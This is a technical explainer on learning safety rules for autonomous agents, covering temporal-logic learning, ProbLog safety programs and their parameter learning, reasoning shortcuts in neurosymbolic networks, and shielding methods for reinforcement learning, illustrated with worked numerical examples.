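Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas, with a simulated user who knew the right one. For 20 of the formulas, any sequence of events was possible. The other 16 belonged to small simulated worlds in which only some sequences are possible. Each run began with about ten labelled traces. When the program compared its guess with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the right one in all 180 runs, after an average of 16.2 answers when any sequence was possible and 12.5 in the simulated worlds. The program was told the size of the right formula to within one, which a real user would not know.

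The program was much less reliable when it took a shortcut and compared its guess with only three rivals per round. It then succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 runs with arbitrary sequences and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the simulated worlds, depending on which rivals it tried first. Testing with 60 random traces exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas from those worlds, and testing with 300 exposed 21. The remaining formulas gave the wrong verdict on at most about 0.2% of random traces, but for a safety rule, those traces may include the accidents.

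The program can also prompt the person for a hint in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". Correct hints that narrowed the search reduced the number of answers needed by up to 16%. Wrong hints could lead the program to settle on a formula that fitted both the hint and the answers before it reached the right one, and they lowered the success rate of the thorough version from 100% to between 54% and 74%. Wrong hints did not cause this drop when the program used hints only to decide which rival formulas to try first. This is therefore the better way for a safety engineer to use hints, since narrowing the search with correct ones saved no more than about two answers per run on average.

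The simulated user never made a mistake, and Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with wrong answers to future work. The current method permanently deletes the right formula after one wrong answer. A person who errs on 2% of questions has a 28% chance of making at least one mistake in 16 answers. The program could ask some questions twice or keep formulas that disagree with a single answer, but either change would require more questions.

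Another limit is that the program asks only about traces that are possible in its current environment. In a simulated taxi world, Roy and Huang's program could not distinguish "eventually deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger, then eventually deliver", because a taxi there cannot deliver anyone it has not picked up. The difference does not matter in that world, but it can matter when the environment changes. If a warehouse has a fence around a pit, every possible trace satisfies "never fall into the pit", so nothing leads the program to ask about the pit or include it in the rule. If someone then removed the fence, the robot would have no rule about the pit. To learn one, the program has to ask about traces that the fence makes impossible.

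## How is safety written as a probabilistic logic program, and how is the program learned?

A probabilistic logic program describes what causes an accident and how likely those causes are, and a computer uses it to work out the probability of an accident. A temporal formula such as G apart specifies only what must never happen, without describing what would cause it.

### Facts, rules and alternatives

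Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the example of a car with an imperfect camera. A simplified version of their ProbLog program has three lines:

```
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate).
safe :- \+crash.
```

The first line is a probabilistic fact, which means there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8. The other two lines are rules, in which ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "\+" means "not". If there is an obstacle ahead and the car accelerates, it crashes with probability 0.9. The situation is safe if there is no crash.

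The 0.9 in the second line is shorthand for a new fact with probability 0.9, which ProbLog adds to the conditions of the rule (*A Table-Based Representation for Probabilistic Logic*, 2021). Here the new fact could stand for "the car cannot stop in time".

If the car accelerates, two facts are uncertain, so there are four possible worlds:

| Obstacle ahead | Cannot stop in time | Probability | Outcome |
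|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | crash |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | safe |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | safe |
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | safe |

ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the probability of a world w is a product:

P(w) = (product of pᵢ over the facts that are true in w) × (product of 1 − pᵢ over the facts that are false in w)

The probability of a query is the sum of P(w) over the worlds where the query is true. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.28, which is also 1 − 0.72.

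The program can include the car's policy as a list of exclusive alternatives, which ProbLog users call an annotated disjunction:

```
0.1::act(nothing); 0.5::act(accelerate); 0.1::act(brake);
0.1::act(left); 0.2::act(right).
```

The semicolons mean that the car takes exactly one of these actions. If the actions were five independent facts instead, the car would accelerate and brake at the same time with probability 0.05, and would select none of the five, not even "nothing", with probability 0.29. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) shows how to build exclusive alternatives out of independent facts by making the choices in sequence. The car does nothing with probability 0.1. Otherwise it accelerates with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the remaining actions are handled the same way.

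With the policy included, the worlds in which the car accelerates and stays safe have a total probability of 0.14. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of accelerating gives 0.28 again. If accelerating is the only way to crash, the policy as a whole is safe with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.64. A shield can use these numbers to make dangerous actions less likely.

### Whatever is missing counts as false

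In a logic program, a statement is true only if some fact or rule makes it true. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, call this the closed-world assumption. It makes prohibitions easy to write:

```
danger :- on(X, Y), wat(X), rub(Y).
safe :- \+danger.
```

The first rule applies if any water container rests on any rubidium container, so "safe" means no such pair exists. Learn-pCTL could not express this rule because its formulas have neither "not" nor "every".

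ProbLog rules can also refer to themselves. For example, an engineer can define X as above Y if X rests on Y, or if X rests on some Z that is above Y. She can then forbid a leaking water container above rubidium in a stack of any height.

The disadvantage is that the program assigns zero probability to any hazard nobody wrote down, so a forgotten rule always makes the car look safer than it is. For example, the simplified car program rates a left turn as perfectly safe because it has no rule about crashing while turning.

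Because the facts are independent, a program can also underestimate danger. Suppose it is foggy one day in ten, and each of two sensors misses an obstacle 90% of the time in fog and 1% of the time otherwise. Each sensor then misses about 10% of obstacles. An engineer who writes the two failures as separate facts will calculate that both fail about 1% of the time, but they actually do so about 8% of the time. To get the correct figure, she has to include fog as a fact and make the failures depend on it.

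### Turning the program into a circuit

A program with 24 uncertain facts has almost 17 million possible worlds. To avoid listing them, Fierens and colleagues replace the variables with the names of objects, convert the program into a weighted Boolean formula, and compile the formula into a circuit. The circuit is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that gives the same answer as summing over all the worlds.

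Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the game Pac-Man. The agent moves left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.2, and otherwise does nothing. There is a ghost on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.1. The probability of running into a ghost is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

When the ghosts move, the probabilities change but the circuit stays the same, so the computer needs to build it only once. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, which can grow exponentially with the length of the program.

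Since the circuit only adds and multiplies, the computer can also calculate how the result changes with each input. If o is the probability of an obstacle and c is the probability of a crash when the car accelerates towards one, then P(safe) = 1 − o × c. The derivative with respect to o is −c, or −0.9 in the example, so raising o by 0.01 lowers P(safe) by 0.009. Neural networks learn using such derivatives, so a ProbLog program can be part of a network's training.

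### Looking further than one step ahead

Yang and colleagues' safety program estimates only whether the next step is safe. It covers just the events that matter for safety, so it doesn't need a full MDP, and it cannot predict the next state.

This is a serious limitation when danger builds up over several steps. Suppose a car is two steps from a wall and needs three steps to stop. Every action is safe for the next step, so the program rates them all as safe, although the crash is already unavoidable.

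For a longer horizon, the engineer has to write the dynamics into the program. She adds a time to each symbol and writes rules for how the car's position at time T + 1 depends on its position and action at time T. A program with ten uncertain facts per step then has 200 uncertain facts over 20 steps, and the circuit can become very large. The temporal logic formula for "no crash within 20 steps" is short only because the MDP already contains the dynamics.

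A model checker can also find the best or worst policy, whereas a ProbLog query gives the probability under the policy written into the program. The program does not include the threshold, so someone has to decide whether 0.28 is acceptable.

### Learning the probabilities

If the logs record everything that matters, the probabilities can be learned by counting. For example, if 45 of 50 accelerations towards an obstacle end in a crash, the estimated probability of a crash is 0.9.

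Logs often leave something out, however. Suppose a car accelerated ten times and crashed four times, but nobody recorded whether there was an obstacle. We know that obstacles are present 80% of the time, and we want to estimate c. Expectation maximisation (EM) starts with a guess, say 0.9, and repeats two calculations:

- Expectation: an obstacle was certainly present in the four crashes, because the program contains no other cause. In each of the six other runs, the probability that there was an obstacle is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.286. The expected number of runs with an obstacle is therefore 4 + 6 × 0.286 ≈ 5.71.
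- Maximisation: the new estimate of c is 4/5.71 = 0.7.

The next two rounds give 0.55 and 0.51, and the estimates approach 0.5, which is correct because 0.8 × 0.5 equals the observed crash rate of 0.4.

If the frequency of obstacles is also unknown, the logs determine only the product o × c. Starting from o = 0.8 and c = 0.9, EM converges to o ≈ 0.57 and c = 0.7, but o = 0.8 with c = 0.5 and o = 0.4 with c = 1 fit the logs equally well. When a driver can see an obstacle ahead, these three solutions predict that accelerating causes a crash 70%, 50% and 100% of the time, respectively.

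Rare accidents are another problem. If a car has accelerated towards an obstacle 20 times without crashing, the estimate of c is zero, and the program rates the action as perfectly safe.

A single estimate also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One crash in two runs and 500 in 1,000 both give 0.5. If all values were equally plausible beforehand, the 95% range is 9% to 91% in the first case and 47% to 53% in the second. *Inference and Learning with Model Uncertainty in Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Verreet, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2022) introduced BetaProbLog, a language that can represent this uncertainty. Any guarantee based on a learned program depends on how accurate the program's probabilities are.

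### Ignoring irrelevant records

ProbLog's standard learning method, LFI-ProbLog, can be very slow when a rule applies to only a few records. In *Speeding-up ProbLog's Parameter Learning*, De Faria and Gusmão (2017) found it slow even with complete data and sped it up for that case. Yang's thesis includes a more general solution, EMPLiFI, which Yang, Jain and colleagues (2022) describe in *Parameter Learning in ProbLog with Annotated Disjunctions*.

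Their example has 102 people. Two smoke, and one of the two has cancer, so the estimated probability of cancer among smokers should be 1/2. LFI-ProbLog attaches this probability to a hidden fact about every person, including the 100 who don't smoke. Their records contain no information about the hidden fact, so the method fills in its current guess. Starting from 0.1, the first new estimate is

(1 + 0 + 100 × 0.1)/102 ≈ 0.108.

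Each round closes only 2/102 of the remaining gap, so after 100 rounds the estimate is still 0.445. EMPLiFI divides the expected number of times that the rule's condition and conclusion are both true by the expected number of times that its condition is true. It leaves out records irrelevant to the rule and reaches 1/2 in one round.

Safety rules often concern rare situations, so most records are irrelevant to them. Learning algorithms stop when another round would hardly improve the fit. If the initial guess was low and learning stops too early, the learned program will underestimate the danger.

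If no record is relevant to a rule, EMPLiFI leaves that rule's probability at the initial guess. An engineer should therefore check how many relevant records each probability is based on, since a probability in the learned program may just be her initial guess.

EMPLiFI can also learn the probabilities of exclusive alternatives. Yang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 throws of a loaded die, recording only the number that came up. LFI-ProbLog gave every number a probability of 1, which is impossible. EMPLiFI's estimates were all within 0.022 of the true values. A warehouse robot needs to learn such probabilities for the possible outcomes of a move, such as placing a container, missing the spot or dropping it.

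They also compared the two methods on a program for an emergency power supply, with 24 unknown probabilities and 10,000 records:

| Share of entries missing | Rounds, EMPLiFI | Rounds, LFI-ProbLog | Speed advantage of EMPLiFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 199 | 407 | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 114 | 1,448 | 5.7 times |
| 50% | 419 | 1,921 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 244 | 579 | 1.01 times |

EMPLiFI always needed fewer rounds, but each round took longer because its circuits were larger. With complete data, the two effects almost cancelled out. EMPLiFI doesn't make up for a shortage of data. In a test with 100 records, both methods gave the same estimates, one of which was 0.045 when the true probability was 0.1.

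*Symbolic Parameter Learning in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) uses a related language and saves time in a different way. Its EM method extracts the necessary equations once, then only re-evaluates them in each round. It needs two equations for each pair of unknown probability and record, which would be 480,000 equations for a problem the size of the power supply.

### Learning the rules

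So far, a person has written the rules and the computer has learned only the numbers. Inductive logic programming learns the rules themselves. The user supplies background knowledge, such as which container rests on which, together with positive and negative examples. The computer looks for rules that, combined with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

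Suppose the positive examples are dangerous warehouses. A typical search goes from general to specific, as in Learn-pCTL, and might end with the rule "danger :- on(X, Y), wat(X), rub(Y)". This rule misses warehouses in which rubidium rests on water, but a logic program can have several rules for the same conclusion. The computer can set aside the examples that the first rule covers and learn a second rule for the rest, so the program can express an "or", which Learn-pCTL lacks.

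A rule in a probabilistic program can be useful without always being right, so the learning program scores rules by how probable they make the data. Suppose 40 of 50 accelerations towards an obstacle ended in a crash, including 18 of 20 on a wet floor and 22 of 30 on a dry one. Replacing one rule with separate rules for wet and dry floors makes the data about three times as probable. This is weak evidence for the split, because even a meaningless split can never make the fit worse. The learning program therefore needs a limit on the number of rules or a penalty for adding them.

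Learning rules takes much more computation than learning probabilities, because the computer has to estimate new probabilities for each set of rules it considers. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) identifies the speed of inference as the usual bottleneck in this kind of learning. *Structure Learning of Probabilistic Logic Programs by Searching the Clause Space* (2013) presents a method that reduces the work by first searching for promising individual rules and then combining them into a program.

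Learning rules is riskier for safety than learning probabilities. If the data contain no crashes on ramps, nothing in them supports adding a rule about ramps, and without one, the program classifies every ramp as safe under the closed-world assumption. A person should at least read the learned rules and look for missing hazards, which is easier with a list of rules than with a neural network.

### From camera images to symbols

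A car's camera produces pixels, but a ProbLog program uses facts such as obstacle(front). DeepProbLog, an extension of ProbLog, connects the two with neural predicates, which are facts whose probabilities come from a neural network. The network receives the image and returns a probability for the fact, such as 0.8, which ProbLog uses like any other probability.

The network can learn even if nobody has marked the obstacles in the images. Suppose each image shows the road just before the car accelerated, and its label is "crash" or "safe". With o = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the program gives "crash" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" a probability of 0.28. Training changes the network to make the correct label more probable, which means raising o for an image labelled "crash" and lowering it for one labelled "safe". The derivatives from the circuit determine the size of each change. After many images,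 the network may have learned to recognise obstacles.

This saves a lot of work because a car can record crashes automatically, while a person would have to mark obstacles by hand. But the network may also have learned something else that predicts crashes equally well.

### Right answer, wrong meaning

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They call it a reasoning shortcut when a network gives the symbols the wrong meaning but the program still predicts the correct labels.

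In the driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network learns both symbols from images labelled only "stop" or "go". If it predicts a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, the car still stops, which matches the label, so the mistake goes undetected.

It does show up when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross a red light in an emergency. The network labels a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on.

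The warehouse has the same problem. Suppose a network classifies containers as water or rubidium, but is trained only on labels for whether a stack is dangerous. If water on rubidium is as dangerous as rubidium on water under the rules, the network can swap the two substances and still predict every label correctly. If the manager later adds a rule that the robot should fetch water to put out a fire, this swap will make the robot bring rubidium.

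Reasoning shortcuts are harmless as long as the rules and the surroundings stay the same and only the final label matters. In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note that it is hard to estimate how common shortcuts are in real applications, but researchers have found them in many benchmark tasks.

### Why more data may not help

Let f be the network, which turns an image into symbols, and let β be the rules, which turn symbols into a label. If f* is the network with the intended meanings, then f fits the labels perfectly whenever

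β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every image x.

This doesn't require f and f* to be the same. If β gives two combinations of symbols the same label, f can confuse them without penalty. Marconato and colleagues show that this remains true even with unlimited data, error-free labels and correct rules.

They also give a way to count the shortcuts, assuming the data include every combination of symbols and the network can learn any mapping. If M combinations lead to the same label, the network can map each of them to any of the M, giving M^M possibilities. Multiplying these numbers across all labels and subtracting 1 for the correct mapping gives the number of shortcuts. This counts only shortcuts that always map a given true combination to the same prediction.

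In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop" (a pedestrian, a red light or both) and one means "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ − 1 = 26 shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

In some tasks, the labels are enough. The overview describes a result for networks that apply the same classifier to each object separately. If the task is to add two handwritten digits, each pair of identical digits has a different total. For example, two fours make 8 and two fives make 10. The network can therefore learn the digits from the totals alone. The general condition is that groups of identical objects must have a different label for each kind of object.

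A safety label can rarely meet this condition because it has only two values. The warehouse has three kinds of object, so at least two kinds must share a label when two objects of the same kind are paired. All three do, since each pair of water containers, rubidium containers or separators is safe.

Even when the condition holds, a small label error can accompany a larger symbol error. With k objects, the upper bound on the symbol error is proportional to the k-th root of the label error. For two objects and a label error of 1%, that root is 10%.

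### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols, for example by marking the pedestrians in a sample of images. This requires the most human work, which learning from final labels was supposed to save.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, which are typical examples of each symbol, so that only a few images need labels.

Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols in different ways. Suppose the driving data also include emergencies, in which the car must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, and an input to the program indicates when there is an emergency. A red light alone is now labelled "stop" only outside emergencies, whereas a pedestrian is labelled "stop" in both cases. The only combinations the network can still confuse are "pedestrian" and "pedestrian and red light", so the number of shortcuts falls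 from 26 to 2² − 1 = 3. In all three, the network recognises the pedestrian correctly.

Engineers can also restrict what the network can learn. In one example from the overview, the label indicates whether two binary digits differ. A network that processes both digits together has 15 possible shortcuts, but one that applies the same classifier to each digit has only one, which is to swap 0 and 1. Training the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols can discourage it from merging pedestrians with red lights, but it doesn't prevent a consistent swap, because swapped symbols contain just as much information.

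How the rules and the network connect also matters. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put the rules and constraints into a single matrix and found that such design choices play a critical role in reducing shortcuts.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies how to determine from the rules, before training, whether shortcuts are possible, and how much computation this takes. The overview describes a simple first check, which is to swap two values of a symbol and see whether all the labels stay the same. Water and rubidium fail this check. A task that passes may still have other shortcuts.

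If shortcuts remain, the network should at least be uncertain about the symbols it may have confused. The BEARS method uses Bayesian estimation for this. But *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows that the common practice of treating symbols as independent can prevent this uncertainty. Suppose the label is "stop" and the network can't tell whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light. If it gives each an independent probability of 0.5, the probability that neither is present is 0.25, which contradicts the label. To make "stop" certain, the network has to be certain of at least one symbol, even if it has no basis for choosing between them. Exclusive alternatives avoid this, because the program can give "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light" a probability of 0.5 each.

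In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues still describe finding remedies that need little labelling as an open problem. Some labelling is probably practical for a safety program, though, because the rules may use only a few symbols. Checking a trained network takes even less work. If it recognises the pedestrian in each of 300 randomly chosen images that contain one, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians under the same conditions.

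## How does an agent use a safety notion when it acts?

A shield applies a formula or a ProbLog program to an agent's choice of actions, removing dangerous actions or making them less likely. Researchers mostly build shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Early in training, the agent tries actions more or less at random, so it needs protection before it has learned which ones are dangerous.

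### Removing dangerous actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from an LTL safety formula and a rough model of the agent's surroundings. The model needs no probabilities, but it must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen.

A program treats the task as a game between the agent and its surroundings. It marks every state that violates the formula. It then marks every state from which the surroundings can force the agent into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that are certain to avoid the marked states.

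For example, a car is driving towards a wall at 3 cells per step, with 5 free cells ahead. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and then it moves. None of these actions hits the wall in the next step, but only braking is safe:

- Accelerating moves the car 4 cells and leaves 1, but at speed 4 it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop.
- Keeping the same speed moves it 3 cells and leaves 2, but at speed 3 it needs 2 + 1 = 3.
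- Braking moves it 2 cells and leaves 3, and at speed 2 it needs only 1.

The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. Either way, the agent can still take any action that cannot lead to a marked state.

In the car example, the engineer has to include the speed in the description of each state. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, let her state limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) directly. Their program calculates these from the positions s at successive steps:

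speed = s_t − s_{t−1}

acceleration = s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2}

A limit on acceleration involves three positions, but the shield only has to store two, because the third is the position that an action would lead to. In general, a limit that involves k + 1 positions needs a memory of k positions, and Cano and colleagues prove that a smaller memory is not always enough.

The fastest method starts with the limit on position and then adds the limits on speed, acceleration and so on, discarding unsafe cases at each stage. It took 24 seconds on a grid of 541 by 121 cells, while two simpler methods exceeded the one-minute time limit. With a higher top speed and looser limits on the same grid, the early stages discarded nothing and all three methods ran out of time.

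### Allowing some risk

If every move can fail, a shield that allows only moves certain to be safe may have to forbid them all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses an MDP. It estimates how other vehicles behave by counting how often each one goes each way, given the agent's position. It also leaves out everything that doesn't affect safety, which made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller in the experiments.

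For each action a, a model checker computes v(a), the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve after that action. If v* is the lowest of these values in the current state, the shield allows a when

δ · v(a) ≤ v*

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. Suppose the risk is 0.02 if a warehouse robot waits, 0.03 if it takes the north corridor and 0.10 if it takes the south corridor. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows risks up to 0.04, so it blocks only the south corridor.

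Because the limit is relative, the agent always has at least one action left. But the limit also becomes looser as the situation becomes more dangerous. If the safest action has a risk of 0.3, the shield allows risks up to 0.6. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks even an action with a risk of one in a billion. Jansen and colleagues tested the method on Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. The shielded agents had fewer accidents and needed far fewer rounds of training.

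*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a more recent tool that uses an absolute limit and is designed to work with standard training software. The user supplies a model, a PCTL property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps" and a maximum risk such as 0.05. The tool computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. If every action in a state exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

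TempestPy takes the property and the threshold separately, so an engineer can use a formula learned by PriTL without its lenient threshold. She also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model, and a mistake in that function will make the shield look up the wrong risks.

In one test, an agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava. With a shield set to a maximum risk of 0.01 or 0.001, it had only a few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. TempestPy lists every state, so it works only for small models. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2025) studies shields that check and adjust each action for robots that need continuous positions and movements.

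A shield's table of risks can be too long for a person to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns such a table into decision trees, which can show an engineer why the shield blocked an action. In its experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

### Small risks add up

Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. This is true for each decision but not for a whole run, because the calculated risk assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the current action.

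Suppose each step along a shortcut has a 5% risk of a crash, and the robot can stop safely after any step. Every step then meets a risk limit of 0.05, but a robot that takes 20 such steps has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of avoiding a crash.

To limit the risk of the whole run, a shield must account for the risk the robot has already taken. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add information to the states of the MDP and restrict the agent's actions accordingly. They prove that the agent meets the required probability of safety during and after training, assuming that the safety-relevant parts of the MDP are known. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is a more recent paper on such guarantees.

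### Making dangerous actions less likely

Instead of an MDP, the shields of Yang and colleagues use a ProbLog program's one-step safety estimates. They multiply the probability of each action by its safety:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

Here π(a | s) is the original probability of choosing action a in state s, and π⁺(a | s) is the new one. The denominator, P_π(safe | s), is the sum of π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) over all actions. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, π⁺ is the probability that the agent chose a, given that the next step is safe.

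In the car example, accelerating has a safety of 0.28 because there is probably an obstacle ahead. The simplified program treats all other actions as safe:

| Action | Original probability | Safety | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| turn left | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
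| turn right | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.31 |

The products add up to 0.64, the safety of the original policy. The safety of the new policy is 0.22 × 0.28 + 0.78 × 1, or about 0.84.

This is a large improvement, but the car still accelerates towards the probable obstacle more than a fifth of the time. If it faced the same situation at 20 independent steps, it would get through all of them safely with probability 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, compared with about one in 7,500 without the shield.

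### Why the new policy is never less safe

Let p(a) be the safety of action a, and let E stand for the average over actions chosen by the original policy. The safety of the original policy is E[p]. The new policy multiplies each action's probability by p(a)/E[p], so its safety is

E[p²]/E[p]

The difference between the two is

E[p²]/E[p] − E[p] = (E[p²] − E[p]²)/E[p]

The numerator on the right is the variance of p, which cannot be negative, so the new policy is at least as safe as the original. In the example, E[p²] is 0.5 × 0.28² + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5392. The variance is 0.5392 − 0.64² = 0.1296, and dividing it by 0.64 gives an increase of 0.2025, from 0.64 to 0.8425.

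The shield therefore helps most when some likely actions are much safer than others. If all actions are equally dangerous, it leaves the policy unchanged. If every action the policy might choose has a safety of zero, the formula divides by zero and the engineer has to provide a fallback.

The proof measures safety with the same program that the shield uses, so if the program or the camera is wrong, the shield can make the car less safe. Suppose the camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle ahead and misses a lorry on the right. Accelerating is then harmless and turning right causes a crash. The shield raises the probability of turning right from 0.2 to 0.31, so the true safety falls from 0.8 to 0.69.

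### Training with the shield in place

Reweighting alone cannot stop an agent from learning a dangerous policy. If accelerating earns a high reward, training may raise the original policy's probability of accelerating to 0.99. The shield then lowers it only to 0.965, and the car's probability of being safe is about 0.31.

Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), to the training. The loss is zero for a policy that is certainly safe and grows as the policy becomes more dangerous. It is about 0.17 for the shielded car with a safety of 0.84, and about 1.19 for the one with a safety of 0.31.

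They call the combined method probabilistic logic policy gradient, or PLPG. It repeatedly changes the parameters θ of the neural network that represents the policy, in the direction

E[ Σ_t ( Ψ_t ∇ log π⁺(a_t | s_t) + α ∇ log P_π⁺(safe | s_t) ) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in θ that increases a quantity fastest. Ψ_t estimates how much reward followed from the action at step t, so the first term makes rewarding actions more likely. The second term makes the policy safer, and α sets its weight. Yang and colleagues print a minus sign in front of α. This is probably a mistake, because training moves θ in the direction that increases reward, so a minus sign there would make the policy less safe.

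With this method, the agent can learn about dangerous actions without trying them, because the ProbLog program calculates the safety of every available action. PLPG also trains the shielded policy itself, which avoids a common problem with blocking shields. When such a shield rejects actions until the agent proposes an acceptable one, many training methods still update the policy as if it had chosen freely. The policy being updated then differs from the one used to act, and training may never reach the best safe policy.

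Yang and colleagues prove that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if it has perfect safety information in every state. Each action is then either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, and reweighting removes the unsafe ones. The proof therefore doesn't cover the uncertain situations for which they designed the method. It also relies on a general theorem about policy gradients. For neural networks, that theorem guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

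### What the experiments measured

Yang and colleagues compared four agents on three games, using two versions of each game. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids fires that stay in place, while in Pacman the fires move. In Car Racing, the agent must keep a car off the grass. The researchers trained each agent for 600,000 steps and repeated every experiment five times.

Except for the unshielded agent, all of them used image sensors with an accuracy above 99%. The blocking agent rounded the sensor readings to 0 or 1, and a variant of it occasionally accepted any action. The table shows the number of safety violations during training, on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs from game to game:

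| Game | No shield | Blocking | Blocking with exceptions | PLPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

PLPG had the fewest violations on average, and its rewards were similar to or slightly higher than those of the other agents. But it was far from safe in most games. In the first version of Pacman, a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 4,500 violations.

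Nearly three quarters of PLPG's advantage over blocking comes from Car Racing. Its sensors detect grass but not the car's speed or friction, so an action that the program classifies as safe can still take the car off the track. The blocking agent relied entirely on this incomplete information, and with perfect sensors it had more violations than the agent without a shield.

PLPG's average advantage over blocking was about the same with perfect sensors (0.24) as with noisy ones (0.23), so the results don't show that the advantage comes from handling noisy sensors better. It probably has more to do with how the agents trained.

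Both parts of the training mattered. Without the safety loss, violations in the first version of Stars rose from 0.01 to 0.29. But too much weight on the safety loss also did harm. When its weight α was 5 instead of 1, violations in that game rose to 0.50 and the reward fell from 0.74 to 0.17. The best α differed between games, so an engineer has to find it by experiment, which means training some agents with a bad value.

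### Looking beyond the next step

A one-step shield can make a whole run more dangerous. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes with equal probability. In a narrow gap, it crashes half the time but is safe once it gets through. A clear lane is safe for one step and then ends in an unavoidable crash. Without a shield, the robot survives 25% of the time. The shield lowers the probability of choosing the gap from 1/2 to 1/3, because the gap is riskier at the next step, and the robot's chance of survival falls to about 17%.

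Yang and colleagues tried looking further ahead in Pacman:

| Steps ahead | Size of the circuit | Seconds to evaluate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not tested |

Looking ahead made the agent safer, but looking a fourth step ahead made the circuit about 45 times as large. If the agent needed one evaluation per training step, 600,000 steps would take more than six months.

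In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning With Sequential Guarantees*, De Smet, Venturato and colleagues propose choosing each action with its probability under the original policy, conditional on the agent staying safe until the horizon. In the two-route example, the robot would then always choose the gap and survive half the time. Applying the variance argument backwards from the last step shows that, with exact calculations, this method is at least as safe over the whole horizon as the original policy. De Smet and colleagues use approximate calculations instead to save time.

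The two-route example disproves their further claim that a one-step shield is safer than no shield over any horizon. Their paper is a short proposal, and they had not yet tested the method.

### Learning how safe a longer behaviour is

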